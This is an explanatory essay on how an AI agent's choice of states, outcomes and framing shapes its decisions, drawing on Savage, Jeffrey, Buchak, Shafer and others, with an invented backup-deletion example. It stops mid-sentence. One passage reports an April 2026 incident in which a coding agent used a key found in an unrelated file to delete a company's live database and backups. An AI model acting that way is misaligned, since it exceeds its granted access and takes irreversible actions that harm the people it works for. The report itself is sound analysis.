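# How an AI Agent's Choice of Outcome Space and Problem Framing Shapes Its Decisions

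## What a decision problem contains and who builds it

A decision problem describes a choice by listing the options open to an agent, the circumstances that affect how each option turns out, and the results that could follow. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose once it has such a list. But someone has to draw up the list, and two different lists can lead the same agent to opposite choices in the same situation.

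AI agents are programs, now usually built on a large language model, that search files, run code and use online services on a person's behalf. An instruction to an agent rarely specifies everything the agent should compare, so developers, users and the agent itself fill in the rest.

### Acts, states and outcomes

The standard vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who explained it in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) with the example of making an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl. A sixth may be rotten, and the cook must either use it or waste it.

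| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg lost | Five-egg omelette |

Each column is a state, a way the world might be that the agent does not control and that helps determine the result of its act. States exclude one another and together cover every possibility, so exactly one of them is true. As a practical test, *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) requires a state to contain enough detail for the agent to work out the result of every act. A state need not lie in the future. The egg is already good or rotten, and the theory applies equally to a bet on a finished horse race if the bettor does not know who won.

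If the cook also doubts whether one bad egg really spoils an omelette, Savage adds states to the problem. The egg is either good or bad, and one bad egg either does or does not spoil an omelette, which makes four states.

Each cell of the table holds an outcome, which Savage called a consequence. An outcome must describe everything about the result that matters to the agent. Savage imagined someone about to go on a picnic who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. If the outcomes are described only as "owns a suit" and "owns a racket", the buyer's preference between them may flip if the buyer learns that the picnic will be nowhere near water. Savage treated buying the suit and buying the racket as acts. The outcomes are things like a swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while the friends swim. When outcomes are described this fully, the agent's ranking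 of them stays the same whatever it learns about the state.

An act is a rule that assigns an outcome to each state, so two acts with the same outcome in every state count as one act. A whole plan can also be a single act, such as "break the egg into the bowl, and if it is rotten, have toast".

To choose between acts, the agent needs a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how good that outcome is by the agent's own lights. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

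EU(act) = sum over all states of P(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state)

The usual rule is to pick the act with the highest expected utility. *Decision Theory, Lecture 1* (Briggs, 2014) applies it to a version of the omelette problem with two acts, using the same bowl or a new one. The egg is good with probability 0.8. Using the same bowl has utility 5 if the egg is good and −1 if it is rotten, which gives 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 3.8. Using a new bowl has utilities 4 and 3, which gives 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8. The cook therefore has no reason to prefer either act.

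### An invented example: the storage bill

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to cut its data storage bill. The agent finds two options. Deleting old backups would save $8,000, and moving them to cheaper storage would save $5,000. If the only outcome the agent compares is the size of the bill, it deletes the backups.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the company will need the data, and it would lose $1,000,000 if it needed the data and didn't have it. For simplicity, assume that utility equals dollars and that the company can recover moved data for free.

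| Act | Data not needed (98%) | Data needed (2%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the backups | $8,000 | −$992,000 | −$12,000 |
| Move the backups | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The agent now moves them because the table changed. It followed the same rule both times and made no arithmetic errors.

The two options tie at a 0.3% chance that the company will need the data, because the expected loss from deleting then equals the extra $3,000 it gains. At 0.2%, deleting is worth $6,000 and is the better option; at 0.4%, it is worth $4,000 and is the worse one. The agent therefore needs to think of the possibility and judge whether its chance is above or below 0.3%, but it does not need a precise probability.

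Like "owns a tennis racket", the description "the bill falls by $8,000" is defective because it leaves out a state that affects how good the outcome is.

### Three ways a frame can differ from the situation

A frame consists of the acts, states and outcomes that an agent compares, together with the words that describe them. The term comes in large part from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), which divides choosing into two phases, first framing the problem and then evaluating the options. A frame can differ from the situation it represents by redescribing the facts, merging some of them or omitting some.

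**Redescription** changes a problem's wording but not its facts. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one group, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain option, now described as 400 people dying. Tversky and Kahneman considered the two problems "effectively identical", since each description can be worked out from the other. A change of choice caused by redescription is a framing effect. The storage agent would show a framing effect if it deleted the backups when told that deleting them "saves $8,000" but moved them when told that keeping them "wastes $8,000".

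**Merging** treats several different possibilities as one. Savage gives the example of a person who cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen. "The brown egg is rotten" is a complete state in this person's problem, yet it covers 2,048 different conditions of the dozen. Savage called a simplified problem like this a small world.

Whether merging does any harm depends on the acts available. Briggs enlarges the omelette problem by asking whether the local pizzeria is open. For a cook who would never order a pizza, the answer affects no outcome, and leaving it out costs nothing. Once the cook may order one if the omelette fails, it matters. On Briggs's figures, breaking the egg into the same bowl and ordering pizza after a disaster comes to 4.2, while the new bowl stays at 3.8. The tie has gone. (Briggs also marks down a meal with no food at all from −1 to −2, so without the pizza plan the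 same bowl would fall to 3.6.)

**Omission** leaves something real out of the frame. Savage distinguished omitting a state from merging states, which a small world does by neglecting distinctions between them. He allowed that omitting a state may be useful when a person regards it as virtually impossible, but the person may be wrong. Economists and statisticians study this danger as misspecification, which occurs when a model, or a set of models, does not contain the true process. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) observes that formal work on decisions often assumes that the correct model is somewhere in the decision-maker's set, and calls this presumption "often questionable".

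The storage agent that looked only at the bill could have merged possibilities or omitted one, and the remedies differ. If it merged "needed" and "not needed" into "backups deleted", it could still choose well without splitting them, provided it valued the merged outcome at the correct average, minus $12,000. But if its only state was "nobody will need this data", it gave that state a probability of 1, and the million-dollar loss would not appear however carefully it valued the outcomes in that state.

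### Who sets an AI agent's frame

Tversky and Kahneman thought that a person's frame depends partly on how the problem is presented and partly on the person's norms, habits and character. More parties help shape an AI agent's frame.

Developers are the first to define the decision problem, and they commonly model an agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) lists the parts: the possible states of the environment, the available actions, the chances of moving from one state to another, what the agent can observe, the user's goals, and a reward for each action in each state. These parts closely match Savage's terms, but a state in this model changes as the agent acts, while a state in Savage's sense does not depend on the act. The closest equivalent to one of Savage's acts is a complete policy, which is a plan for what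 to do after every possible observation.

Much of this is in place before anyone uses the agent. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business of building such tasks for the research organisation Epoch AI. They explain that the builder supplies the actions the model can take, the simulated setting that determines their effects, a prompt that states the objective, and a grader that scores the attempt. The setting might be a copy of a holiday-rental website and the objective to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing. Each of these choices shapes the frame. For example, a grader for programming tasks may check only whether the code passes a set of tests, which makes good and clumsy engineering the same outcome. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass while some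 are better engineered than others.

The developer's choices also limit what the agent can find out. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), the environment provides the tools, the task descriptions and the scoring, and the agent receives no information beyond the tool descriptions and what the tools return. The storage agent, for example, has to guess when anyone last opened a backup if no tool shows this.

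The user contributes the request, which usually leaves gaps. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its wording and the available context do not determine which sequence of actions the user wants. "Cut the storage bill" is underspecified unless the context rules out deletion. An agent that acts on such a request anyway has to assume what the user meant.

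*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested how well models fill such gaps. Researchers collected 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, left some out of the prompt, and checked whether the models still met them. The models often did, but inconsistently, and when a developer updated a model, its performance was more likely to get worse on requirements left out of the prompt than on those included. Writing every requirement into one prompt did not help, because the models struggled to follow such long instructions.

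*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in agents that research a question and write up the answer. For many queries, leaving out even one key detail made the answer cover less of what the user needed. Omitting a limit on the question's scope or making a technical term vaguer did more damage than omitting a personal preference. The agents sometimes asked for clarification or stated an assumption, and sometimes continued without noticing the gap. An incomplete answer is a milder failure than a lost backup, so these results are only indirect evidence about agents that can delete things.

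Developers intend some of this gap-filling. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes its rules for model behaviour, OpenAI expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details itself while limiting side effects, for instance by favouring reversible steps. OpenAI also concedes that the model "rarely knows the user's full situation". A storage agent that took this advice would have a reason to move the backups that isn't in the bill, because a move can be undone.

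The agent also writes its own plan and lists its own options, sometimes including one that nobody intended. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the founder's account. The agent ran into a problem with its credentials while working in a test version of the software. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete stored data, which turned out to be tied to the live database. The cloud provider later restored the data.

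The agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying. That admission is weak evidence of how it had framed the problem, since a model can produce an apology to suit the conversation. The admission also does not establish whether the agent overlooked the live database or considered the risk and dismissed it. According to the founder, the agent itself added the option of using that key.

### Five views of how to choose a frame

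Savage admitted to being "unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds", his term for simplified decision problems, and thought the choice might always rest on judgement and experience. Five views go further. The first, which starts from Savage's own work, is that a small world is sound if it ranks the acts as the grand world would, that is, the complete problem with every distinction that matters to the agent. A rival view is that the agent constructs states and outcomes while deciding, rather than finding them already there. A third is that frames take effort to use, so the best one is the one whose better decisions justify that effort. A fourth, from the literature on misspecification, is that the agent should assume its model is wrong and look for acts that would still turn out tolerably. The fifth comes from research on awareness growth, which means coming to consider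 a state, outcome or act that the frame did not contain. On this view, a frame is provisional and should grow as the agent learns.

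## The view that a simplified problem must agree with the complete one

Savage's theory starts with a person making a single decision about how to live, choosing a plan that covers every contingency. Savage summed up this approach with the proverb "Look before you leap", but called it "utterly ridiculous" if carried to extremes, because nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. In practice, people leave most decisions until they arise. Savage took this to mean that they separate a simplified problem, or "small world", from the complete one, the "grand world", and plan ahead only within the small world. Binmore (2017) concludes in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that the theory is meant only for small worlds, but Savage also tried to work out when a small world gives the right answer.

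He compared it with the grand world "tongue in cheek", because nobody can write the grand world down. He imagined a man called Jones who can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. The obvious analysis treats these as three certain results, but how good each one is for Jones depends on what happens later. The convertible is more fragile than the sedan, and is the better choice only if he gets the long holiday he hopes for somewhere warm. He will regret buying either car if illness in the family causes a financial emergency, and will be glad he bought one if prices rise sharply.

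"Owning the convertible" is therefore an outcome in the small world but an act in the grand world, where its result depends on the state. Savage thought this was typical. A small world simplifies a problem by grouping grand-world states together and by treating grand-world acts as outcomes. The utility of such an outcome has to be an average over everything the small world leaves out.

### Microcosms and pseudo-microcosms

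Savage derived probability and utility from seven postulates about preferences, one of which rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. He called a small world that satisfies all seven a **pseudo-microcosm**. Such a world may still misrepresent the grand world. A **microcosm** is a pseudo-microcosm that also has the same probabilities as the grand world and gives each outcome a utility equal to its expected utility in the grand world.

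To his surprise, the utilities in a pseudo-microcosm always come out right. The probabilities may not, as he showed with a mathematical example. Let the grand world be a square with sides of length 1. Each point is a state, and the probability of any region is its area. The small world records only the horizontal position, x. The prizes are nothing, or some multiple of a prize h whose value can vary from point to point. A person's choices among bets in this small world then imply the following probability density for x:

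q(x) = (average of h on the vertical line at x) ÷ (average of h over the whole square)

The true density is 1 everywhere. The two densities agree only if h has the same average on every vertical line. If h = 2x, for instance, the right half of the square gets a probability of 3/4 instead of 1/2.

The same thing can happen to Jones. Suppose the convertible is worth 3 to him in a hot summer and 1 in a cold one, and the two are equally likely, so its average value is 2. One lottery ticket wins the car if the summer is hot, and another wins it if the summer is cold. The first ticket is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to him and the second 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so he sensibly prefers the first. Multiplying the true probability by the car's average value would make each ticket worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. An observer who assumed the car was always worth 2 to Jones would infer from his valuations that he thought a hot summer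 75% likely.

So an agent with accurate forecasts and accurate average values can still choose badly if it multiplies them together. To rule this out, the difference in value between any two outcomes must be the same, on average, whichever small-world event occurs. An ordinary lottery meets this condition because the numbers drawn from a drum are unrelated to how much Jones will enjoy a car. Savage conceded that in other cases nobody can check the condition without taking the grand world "much too seriously". He thought people were unlikely to be fooled by a pseudo-microcosm, but he saw the lack of a usable test as a reason for caution.

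Gyntelberg and Hansen (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory with "Small Worlds"*, build some of this agreement into the theory. Their decision-maker creates a separate small world for each group of related decisions and uses ordinary probabilities within it. Further axioms tie all the small worlds to one grand world. One axiom requires a guaranteed outcome to be equally good in every small world. That is reasonable for a fully described outcome, but "owning the convertible" is not fully described, because its value depends on facts that some small worlds include and others omit.

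### Partition invariance

A partition divides the possibilities into cells, with each possibility in exactly one cell. A decision rule is partition invariant if it ranks the acts in the same order however finely the agent divides the possibilities. Such a rule would make it easier to ensure that a simplified problem agrees with the complete one.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey supplied a formula with this property in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). He dropped Savage's separate categories and treated acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, which are things that can be true or false. The value of an act A is then:

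V(A) = sum over cells C of P(C given A) × V(A and C)

To see why the choice of cells makes no difference, start with the finest partition, whose cells w settle everything the agent cares about. There the value of A is the sum of P(w given A) × u(w). Now gather some of these fine cells into a larger cell C. The value of "A and C" is the average over its members, which is the sum of P(w given A and C) × u(w). The formula multiplies this by P(C given A). By the rules of probability,

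P(C given A) × P(w given A and C) = P(w given A)

so C contributes exactly what its members contributed separately. Each w belongs to exactly one larger cell, so the total does not change.

Savage's formula does not guarantee that a simplified problem will agree with the complete one. Joyce (2000) points out in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* that the formula is sure to be right only in grand-world problems, where the act and the state together settle everything the agent cares about. People face only small-world problems, which require a partition-invariant theory, so Joyce considers invariance "not an optional virtue".

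The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives another reason. If different acts have the highest expected utility on different accurate partitions, then having the highest expected utility on some accurate partition can't make an act the right choice, because "too many acts have the same credential".

A theory that gives up probabilities still faces the problem. Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, accuses supporters of Conviction Narrative Theory, a rival to probabilistic theories, of faulting those theories for failing in grand worlds without holding their own theory to the same test.

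### What the coarse frame leaves the agent to work out

Jeffrey's formula works on any partition, but it needs the right value for each cell. Consider the storage agent from the previous section, and give it the coarsest possible frame, with "the bill is cut" as the only outcome. Both acts are certain to cut the bill, so the formula reduces to:

V(delete) = 1 × V(delete and bill cut) = −$12,000

V(move) = 1 × V(move and bill cut) = $5,000

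This answer is right, but only because the −$12,000 already includes the chance of needing the data. "Bill cut" needs a different value under each act. An agent that gave it any single value would rate the two acts as equally good. If the agent thought it was equally likely to choose either act, the value of "bill cut" on its own would be −$3,500, which is wrong for both.

This frame is defective from the start in Savage's table, because an outcome there has the same utility wherever it appears. Savage would have to split "bill cut" into at least two outcomes. With Jeffrey's formula, the agent can keep the coarse description and give it different values in different places.

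Partition invariance is useful when someone else has already estimated the average cost of an action. Suppose the company's records team tells the agent that deleting a set of backups costs $20,000 on average in lost data. The agent subtracts that from the $8,000 saving and gets −$12,000, without considering lawsuits, outages or anything else that might make the company need its files. If nobody has made that estimate, the agent can't use partition invariance to tell that its figure is wrong.

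Some simplified problems agree with the complete one more easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who cares only about health, worth 4, and wisdom, worth 8, and considers an act that makes all four combinations equally likely. Averaging over the combinations gives 0.25 × (12 + 4 + 8 + 0) = 6. Taking each desire separately gives 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6. With 20 such desires, the second method needs only 20 probabilities, while the first covers more than a million combinations. But the second method works only if the utilities add up, which they would not if, say, wisdom were worth more to a healthy person.

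### A rule that changes with the partition

Some philosophers think expected utility is too restrictive about risk. Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) defends an alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, which allows a cautious agent to give more weight to worse outcomes. The agent ranks the outcomes from worst to best and starts with the utility of the worst. It then adds the increase in utility from each outcome to the next, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting the better outcome or one ranked above it. Expected utility uses p itself. Buchak's usual example of a cautious agent uses r(p) = p², which makes every uncertain improvement count for less than it does in expected utility.

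This rule is not partition invariant. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, show this with a gamble that pays 0, 1 or 2 units of utility, each with probability 1/3. Its risk-weighted value is:

0 + (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9

Now merge the two lower outcomes. Given that one of them occurs, each has probability 1/2, so together they are worth 0 + (1/2)² × 1 = 1/4. The gamble now pays 1/4 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, and its value is:

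1/4 + (1/3)² × (2 − 1/4) = 4/9

The gamble's expected utility is 1 under both descriptions. A risk-weighted agent choosing between the gamble and a certain 0.5 would take the gamble under the first description and refuse it under the second, even though it valued the merged outcome correctly by its own rule.

Buchak accepts that the theory therefore applies only to grand-world problems. Thoma and Weisberg argue that this undermines one of the main reasons for adopting it, which is that it can explain the Allais preferences. In the problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, people make two choices:

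- Option A is $1 million for certain. Option B is an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- Option C is a 10% chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing. Option D is an 11% chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing.

Most people prefer A to B, and many of them also prefer C to D. No assignment of utilities to the three sums of money gives A a higher expected utility than B and C a higher one than D. Some defenders of expected utility reply that winning nothing after turning down a sure million is a different outcome from simply winning nothing. Risk-weighted utility allows both preferences, for example when the three sums have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and r(p) = p².

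But in the grand world, a million dollars is itself a gamble. The winner may fall ill, lose the money in a lawsuit, or have a better life than expected. Thoma and Weisberg replaced each sum with a bell curve centred on its original utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and recalculated the values.

| Option | Risk-weighted value, sums taken as final | Risk-weighted value, sums taken as gambles |
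|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.887 |
| B | 0.9901 | 0.900 |
| C | 0.02 | −0.073 |
| D | 0.0121 | −0.079 |

B now beats A because A's appeal was its certainty, and A is not certain in the grand world. C still beats D, so the preferences follow the pattern recommended under expected utility theory.

Thoma and Weisberg then varied the exponent in the risk function (2 in the example above) from 1 to 10, looking for values that would restore the usual preferences. At a standard deviation of 0.2, they found none that worked, because D overtook C before A overtook B. At 0.19, only exponents somewhere between 2.5 and 2.6 worked. At 0.1, anything from 2.05 to almost 2.9 worked, but a spread that small implies a less than one in a billion trillion chance that a million dollars will fail to lead to a better life than the one the person expected without it.

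They also think an exponent of 2 is already extreme. Someone with that risk function would turn down an even chance of winning $299 or losing $100.

In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) defends the need for detail. On the risk-weighted view, a gamble inside a larger gamble has no fixed value, because what it contributes depends on the rest of the larger gamble. An agent therefore has to know what the final outcomes are, and Buchak thinks a good theory should require this because those outcomes are what ultimately matter.

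Buchak also disputes the bell curves. A million dollars mainly makes the worst possibilities less likely, so its curve should have a long tail on the low side, and the curve for winning nothing should have a long tail on the high side. The Allais preferences return at an exponent of 2 if the curves have these tails and a scale of 0.17, and if $5 million has a utility of 1.3 instead of 2. The million then has a 0.3% chance of yielding a utility below 0.5.

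This helps less than you might expect from the figure of 0.17, because skewing a bell curve also narrows it. The standard deviation of these curves is about 0.106, close to the value Thoma and Weisberg found implausible. The chance that life with the million turns out no better than the average life without it is about 3 in 10 million. That is far higher than before, but still very low for a life that could include serious illness or bankruptcy.

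Buchak's other reply is that a thought experiment defines its own grand world. Someone answering the Allais question should accept the million as described, just as someone answering the trolley problem should not propose to jump in front of the trolley. The Allais preferences are then reasonable, and risk-weighted utility explains the reasoning behind them. As evidence that the pattern does not depend on money, Buchak cites a small study of health choices in which 14 of 38 people showed it.

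This is a fair defence of the theory as an account of that reasoning. But it offers little guidance to an agent facing a real choice, because the outcomes of real choices nearly always lead to further uncertainty. The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed letting the agent decide where its outcomes end and ignore whatever follows. Thoma and Weisberg object that the recommendation would then depend heavily on the framing, and that an agent would have to treat the same detail as irrelevant in one choice and important in the next.

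They also argue that even an agent that accepts Buchak's theory would often do better to use expected utility when it works with a simplified problem. Buchak holds that, on plausible assumptions, expected utility and risk-weighted utility recommend nearly the same acts in the grand world. Expected utility in a small world matches expected utility in the grand world, so it should also come close to the grand-world risk-weighted answer, while risk-weighted utility in a small world may differ from that answer considerably more.

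In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak rejects Briggs's objection that agents who follow risk-weighted utility lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions. *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) argues that expected utility forbids reasonable preferences. It also argues that an agent who finds two options equally good should not mind leaving the choice between them to chance, a condition that risk-weighted utility violates.

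### Jeffrey's framework and its costs

An agent that wants partition invariance can use Jeffrey's formula, but P(C given A) measures how strongly the act is evidence for C, which can be a poor guide to choosing an act. In Newcomb's problem, the agent may take a closed box alone or together with a clear box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that the million is there but has no effect on whether it is. Causal decision theorists, including Joyce, conclude that the agent should take both boxes.

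Joyce keeps the form of Jeffrey's formula but replaces P(C given A) with the probability of C on the supposition that the agent does A, worked out from what A would bring about. These probabilities obey the ordinary rules of probability, so the proof of invariance still holds. In Newcomb's problem, if the states are the two possible predictions, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each. If the states are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", neither act is better in both states, but the causal calculation still favors taking both boxes by $1,000.

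David Lewis's causal formula works only with suitable states. It multiplies the probability of each state by the utility of doing the act in that state. If the agent groups possibilities by how good they are, each state fixes the utility whatever the agent does, and all acts get the same value. Lewis avoided this by using only states that specify how the things the agent cares about depend on its acts. Stern's *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) argues that a version of Lewis's theory can handle small-world problems if causal models describe those dependencies.

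A second drawback is that, in Jeffrey's theory, an observer usually can't determine an agent's exact probabilities from its preferences, as the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved. In Savage's theory, preferences that satisfy the postulates fix a single set of probabilities. Suppose an agent considers a good result and a bad one equally likely, and gives them values of 1 and −1. Bolker's equations show that a second agent would rank everything in the same order if it gave the good result a probability of 75% and a value of 1, and the bad result a probability of 25% and a value of −3. Joyce responds by placing separate requirements on beliefs instead of trying to derive them all from preferences. Joyce also argues that Savage gets his unique probabilities only by assuming an implausibly rich set of options.

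The Jeffrey–Bolker framework suits an agent that is part of the world it models. Some of its defenders argued in 2025 that a theory for such an agent should satisfy two conditions. **Richness** requires the theory to cover every proposition the agent can consider, including propositions about the agent itself. **Austerity** requires it to leave out whatever the agent considers impossible.

Savage's framework fails in two ways. First, it assigns probabilities to states but not to acts, so "I will delete the backups" has no probability. A storage agent might well need probabilities for its own acts, for example to plan for the chance that it will misread a file list tomorrow. Second, Savage requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. The storage agent would have to rank an act that loses the company $992,000 if nobody needs the data and saves it $8,000 if somebody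 does, although no act available to the agent would have that effect. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, the agent's own acts are propositions like any others, so they can have probabilities, and the agent need not consider acts that it thinks impossible.

The philosopher Isaac Levi objected to the first of these advantages, arguing that an agent cannot predict its act while still deciding what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce replied that a deliberating agent may legitimately assign probabilities to its own acts, though causal decision theory does not depend on them.

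Austerity carries a different risk because it depends on what the agent believes. A storage agent that is wrongly certain nobody will need the backups can still meet both conditions. Partition invariance would not expose the mistake, because the agent would delete the backups under every partition of the possibilities it recognises.

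## The view that states and outcomes are made in the act of deciding

Savage judged a small world by whether it agreed with the grand world. Constructive decision theory drops this test. It holds that people work out states, outcomes and preferences while deciding, so they have no complete set of them that a simplified problem could match. A frame is then a kind of argument for a choice, and it may be strong or weak.

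*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2018) traces this view to Savage. In his omelette example, the cook comes up with the states by asking what could be wrong with the sixth egg. Later theorists assumed that the states are given as part of the decision problem, but real options are usually described in terms such as "buy 100 shares of IBM" or "leave the money in the bank". The agent has to ask when one option would turn out better than the other, and it uses the answers as its states.

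### Why the grand world may be out of reach

Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, argues that people cannot have preferences about a grand world, where the complete description of a state would answer every question anyone could ask about the past, present and future. Kim argues that even with unlimited time, memory and computing power, no human being could take in such a description, so none could form an opinion about it. Someone asked to rank three sounds too high-pitched for people to hear may give an order, but it expresses no judgement, and there is no point in insisting that it be consistent. Kim thinks that, for the same reason, there are no grand-world preferences for the usual consistency requirements to apply to.

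A computer might take in far longer descriptions than a person can. But Kim also doubts that complete descriptions exist, because a description may be complete only relative to a language, and someone can always add to the language.

A defender of Savage's comparison could argue for a weaker requirement, that a simplified problem is detailed enough if no further detail would change the choice. Kim calls this condition refinement stability. In Kim's example, Carl has inherited enough money for a trip to the Maldives. He could invest it instead, and if the investment succeeds, he can afford to climb Everest.

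Suppose, using invented numbers, that the investment has a 60% chance of working, and Carl values Everest at 10, the Maldives at 5 and staying at home at 0. Investing is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so he invests. Then he asks whether he would reach the summit. The weather is equally likely to be good or bad, and a climb that stops short of the summit is worth only 4. An Everest trip is now worth 7 on average, so investing is worth 0.6 × 7 = 4.2, which is less than the Maldives. His first version of the problem was not stable, because adding the weather changed his best choice from investing to going to the Maldives.

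A stronger form of the condition also requires the problem's probabilities and utilities to agree with those of every refinement. Savage's microcosm requires the same agreement, but with the grand world. Carl can test his problem against the questions he thinks of, but some refinements are as hard to grasp as the grand world.

### A frame as an argument by analogy

If there is no grand world to copy, a decision analysis needs some other justification. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) treated expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy. It compares the choice with the position of a gambler in a pure game of chance, who knows the possible results, the odds and the prizes. The comparison may be unconvincing, and Shafer thought other arguments were sometimes better.

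The storage agent put the chance that the company would need its old data at 2%. If that figure comes from years of records on how often staff restored backups, the agent is in much the same position as the gambler. But if it is a guess, the analogy is weak, and the calculation looks more precise than the evidence allows.

Shafer applied a different analogy to his own house in Kansas, as he recounts in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016). The house was built in stages, and he wanted to know whether the kitchen or the room next to it was the original building. His evidence came from the ceiling, the crawl space, the neighbours and what he knew of local habits. He analysed it both with ordinary probabilities and with his own theory of belief functions.

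In the simplest belief function, a piece of evidence resembles a witness who is reliable with probability p. It supports a conclusion to degree p and leaves the remaining 1 − p uncommitted, whereas ordinary probability would give the remainder to the opposite conclusion. Two independent pieces of evidence for the same conclusion, with reliabilities p₁ and p₂, support it to this degree:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

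If the crawl space supports the kitchen to degree 0.6 and a neighbour's story supports it to degree 0.5, the combined support is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The remaining 0.2 does not count as support for the room next door.

This method needs a frame too, and Shafer's test for whether the frame is detailed enough is whether it can express what the evidence suggests. For example, if clues at a burglary point to an inside job, Sherlock Holmes's list of possibilities has to distinguish insiders from outsiders. Other clues may suggest that the burglar was tall. If an insider could have used a stool, the list also has to cover whether a stool was available, because otherwise Holmes would treat connected clues as independent.

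In a 1982 paper that went unpublished for decades, Shafer made a similar point about values. The goals people adopt have limited detail, so an agent can score its options by how well they serve those goals, without tracing every consequence into the distant future. This was his answer to Savage's problem of how to choose a small world.

In his published reply to *Savage Revisited*, the statistician John Pratt called decisions that conflict with expected utility incoherent and thought it "a waste of time" to look for some other kind of rationality in them. Howard Raiffa, who worked with Pratt, accepted that real people fall short of the ideal but held that there was only one. According to Shafer, Amos Tversky agreed with him that Pratt's rhetoric was excessive, but admitted that he also agreed with Raiffa whenever the two of them talked.

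Pratt's reply does not address Shafer's main point. An agent can be coherent within a badly chosen frame, so coherence cannot show that the agent's situation resembles a gambler's.

### When an agent can look before it leaps

Savage contrasted "Look before you leap" with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", which his son quotes in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020). In Binmore's interpretation, an agent that looks before it leaps imagines in advance every course that events might take and asks what it would believe afterwards. These snap judgements will probably conflict, so the agent adjusts them, trusting some more than others, until they are consistent. Savage did something similar when he revised his answers to Allais's two choices after learning that they were inconsistent.

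In Bayesian statistics, a person usually starts with prior probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. Binmore's account reverses this order. The agent first works out what it would believe after each possible piece of evidence, then summarises those beliefs in a prior. For Binmore, Bayes' rule is then only a "book-keeping tool" that saves the agent from remembering them all.

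A world is small, in this sense, if the agent can examine the implications of every possible event in advance. Binmore thinks games in game theory are small worlds almost by definition. Science is not one, because nobody can guess what possibilities future scientists will take seriously. In a large world, the agent will encounter events whose implications it never examined. It would be foolish not to reconsider its opinions then, and the new ones may differ from those Bayes' rule would have given it.

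Binmore suggests using the old probabilities to set limits on the new ones. A new event's lower probability is the probability of the largest old event that guarantees it, and its upper probability is the probability of the smallest old event that it guarantees. The agent then values a gamble by averaging the two.

Suppose the storage agent had thought of only one reason why the company might need its data, a lawsuit, and put the chance at 0.2%. It now learns that auditors may ask for the data as well. "Somebody needs the data" has a lower probability of 0.2%, because a lawsuit guarantees it, and an upper probability of 100%, because it is possible in every state of the old frame, with or without a lawsuit. The agent is indifferent between deleting and moving the backups when the probability that somebody needs the data is 0.3%. A weighted average of the two bounds reaches 0.3% when the upper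 bound gets only about a thousandth of the weight. So the choice depends almost entirely on the weight, and the old frame gives no basis for choosing it.

### Choices written as programs

Blume and colleagues formalize the constructive view as a theorem. They start with descriptions of choices, written in a very simple programming language, and derive the states and outcomes, whereas Savage started with states and outcomes and used them to define acts.

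The language has tests and primitive choices. A test is a yes-or-no question about the world, such as "are the backups old?", and the agent can combine tests using "and" and "not". A primitive choice is a simple action such as "delete" or "move". If t is a test and a and b are choices, then "if t then a else b" is also a choice. Both a and b may contain further tests.

The agent has preferences between these programs, and the main requirement on them is a cancellation axiom. *Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) states it for an agent that can compare any two programs. The axiom applies to two equally long lists of programs that lead to the same primitive choices, counting repeats, however the tests turn out. Such lists are equally good as a whole, so if every program on the first list except the last is at least as good as its counterpart on the second, the last program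 on the second list must be at least as good as the last on the first.

The storage agent could compare these lists:
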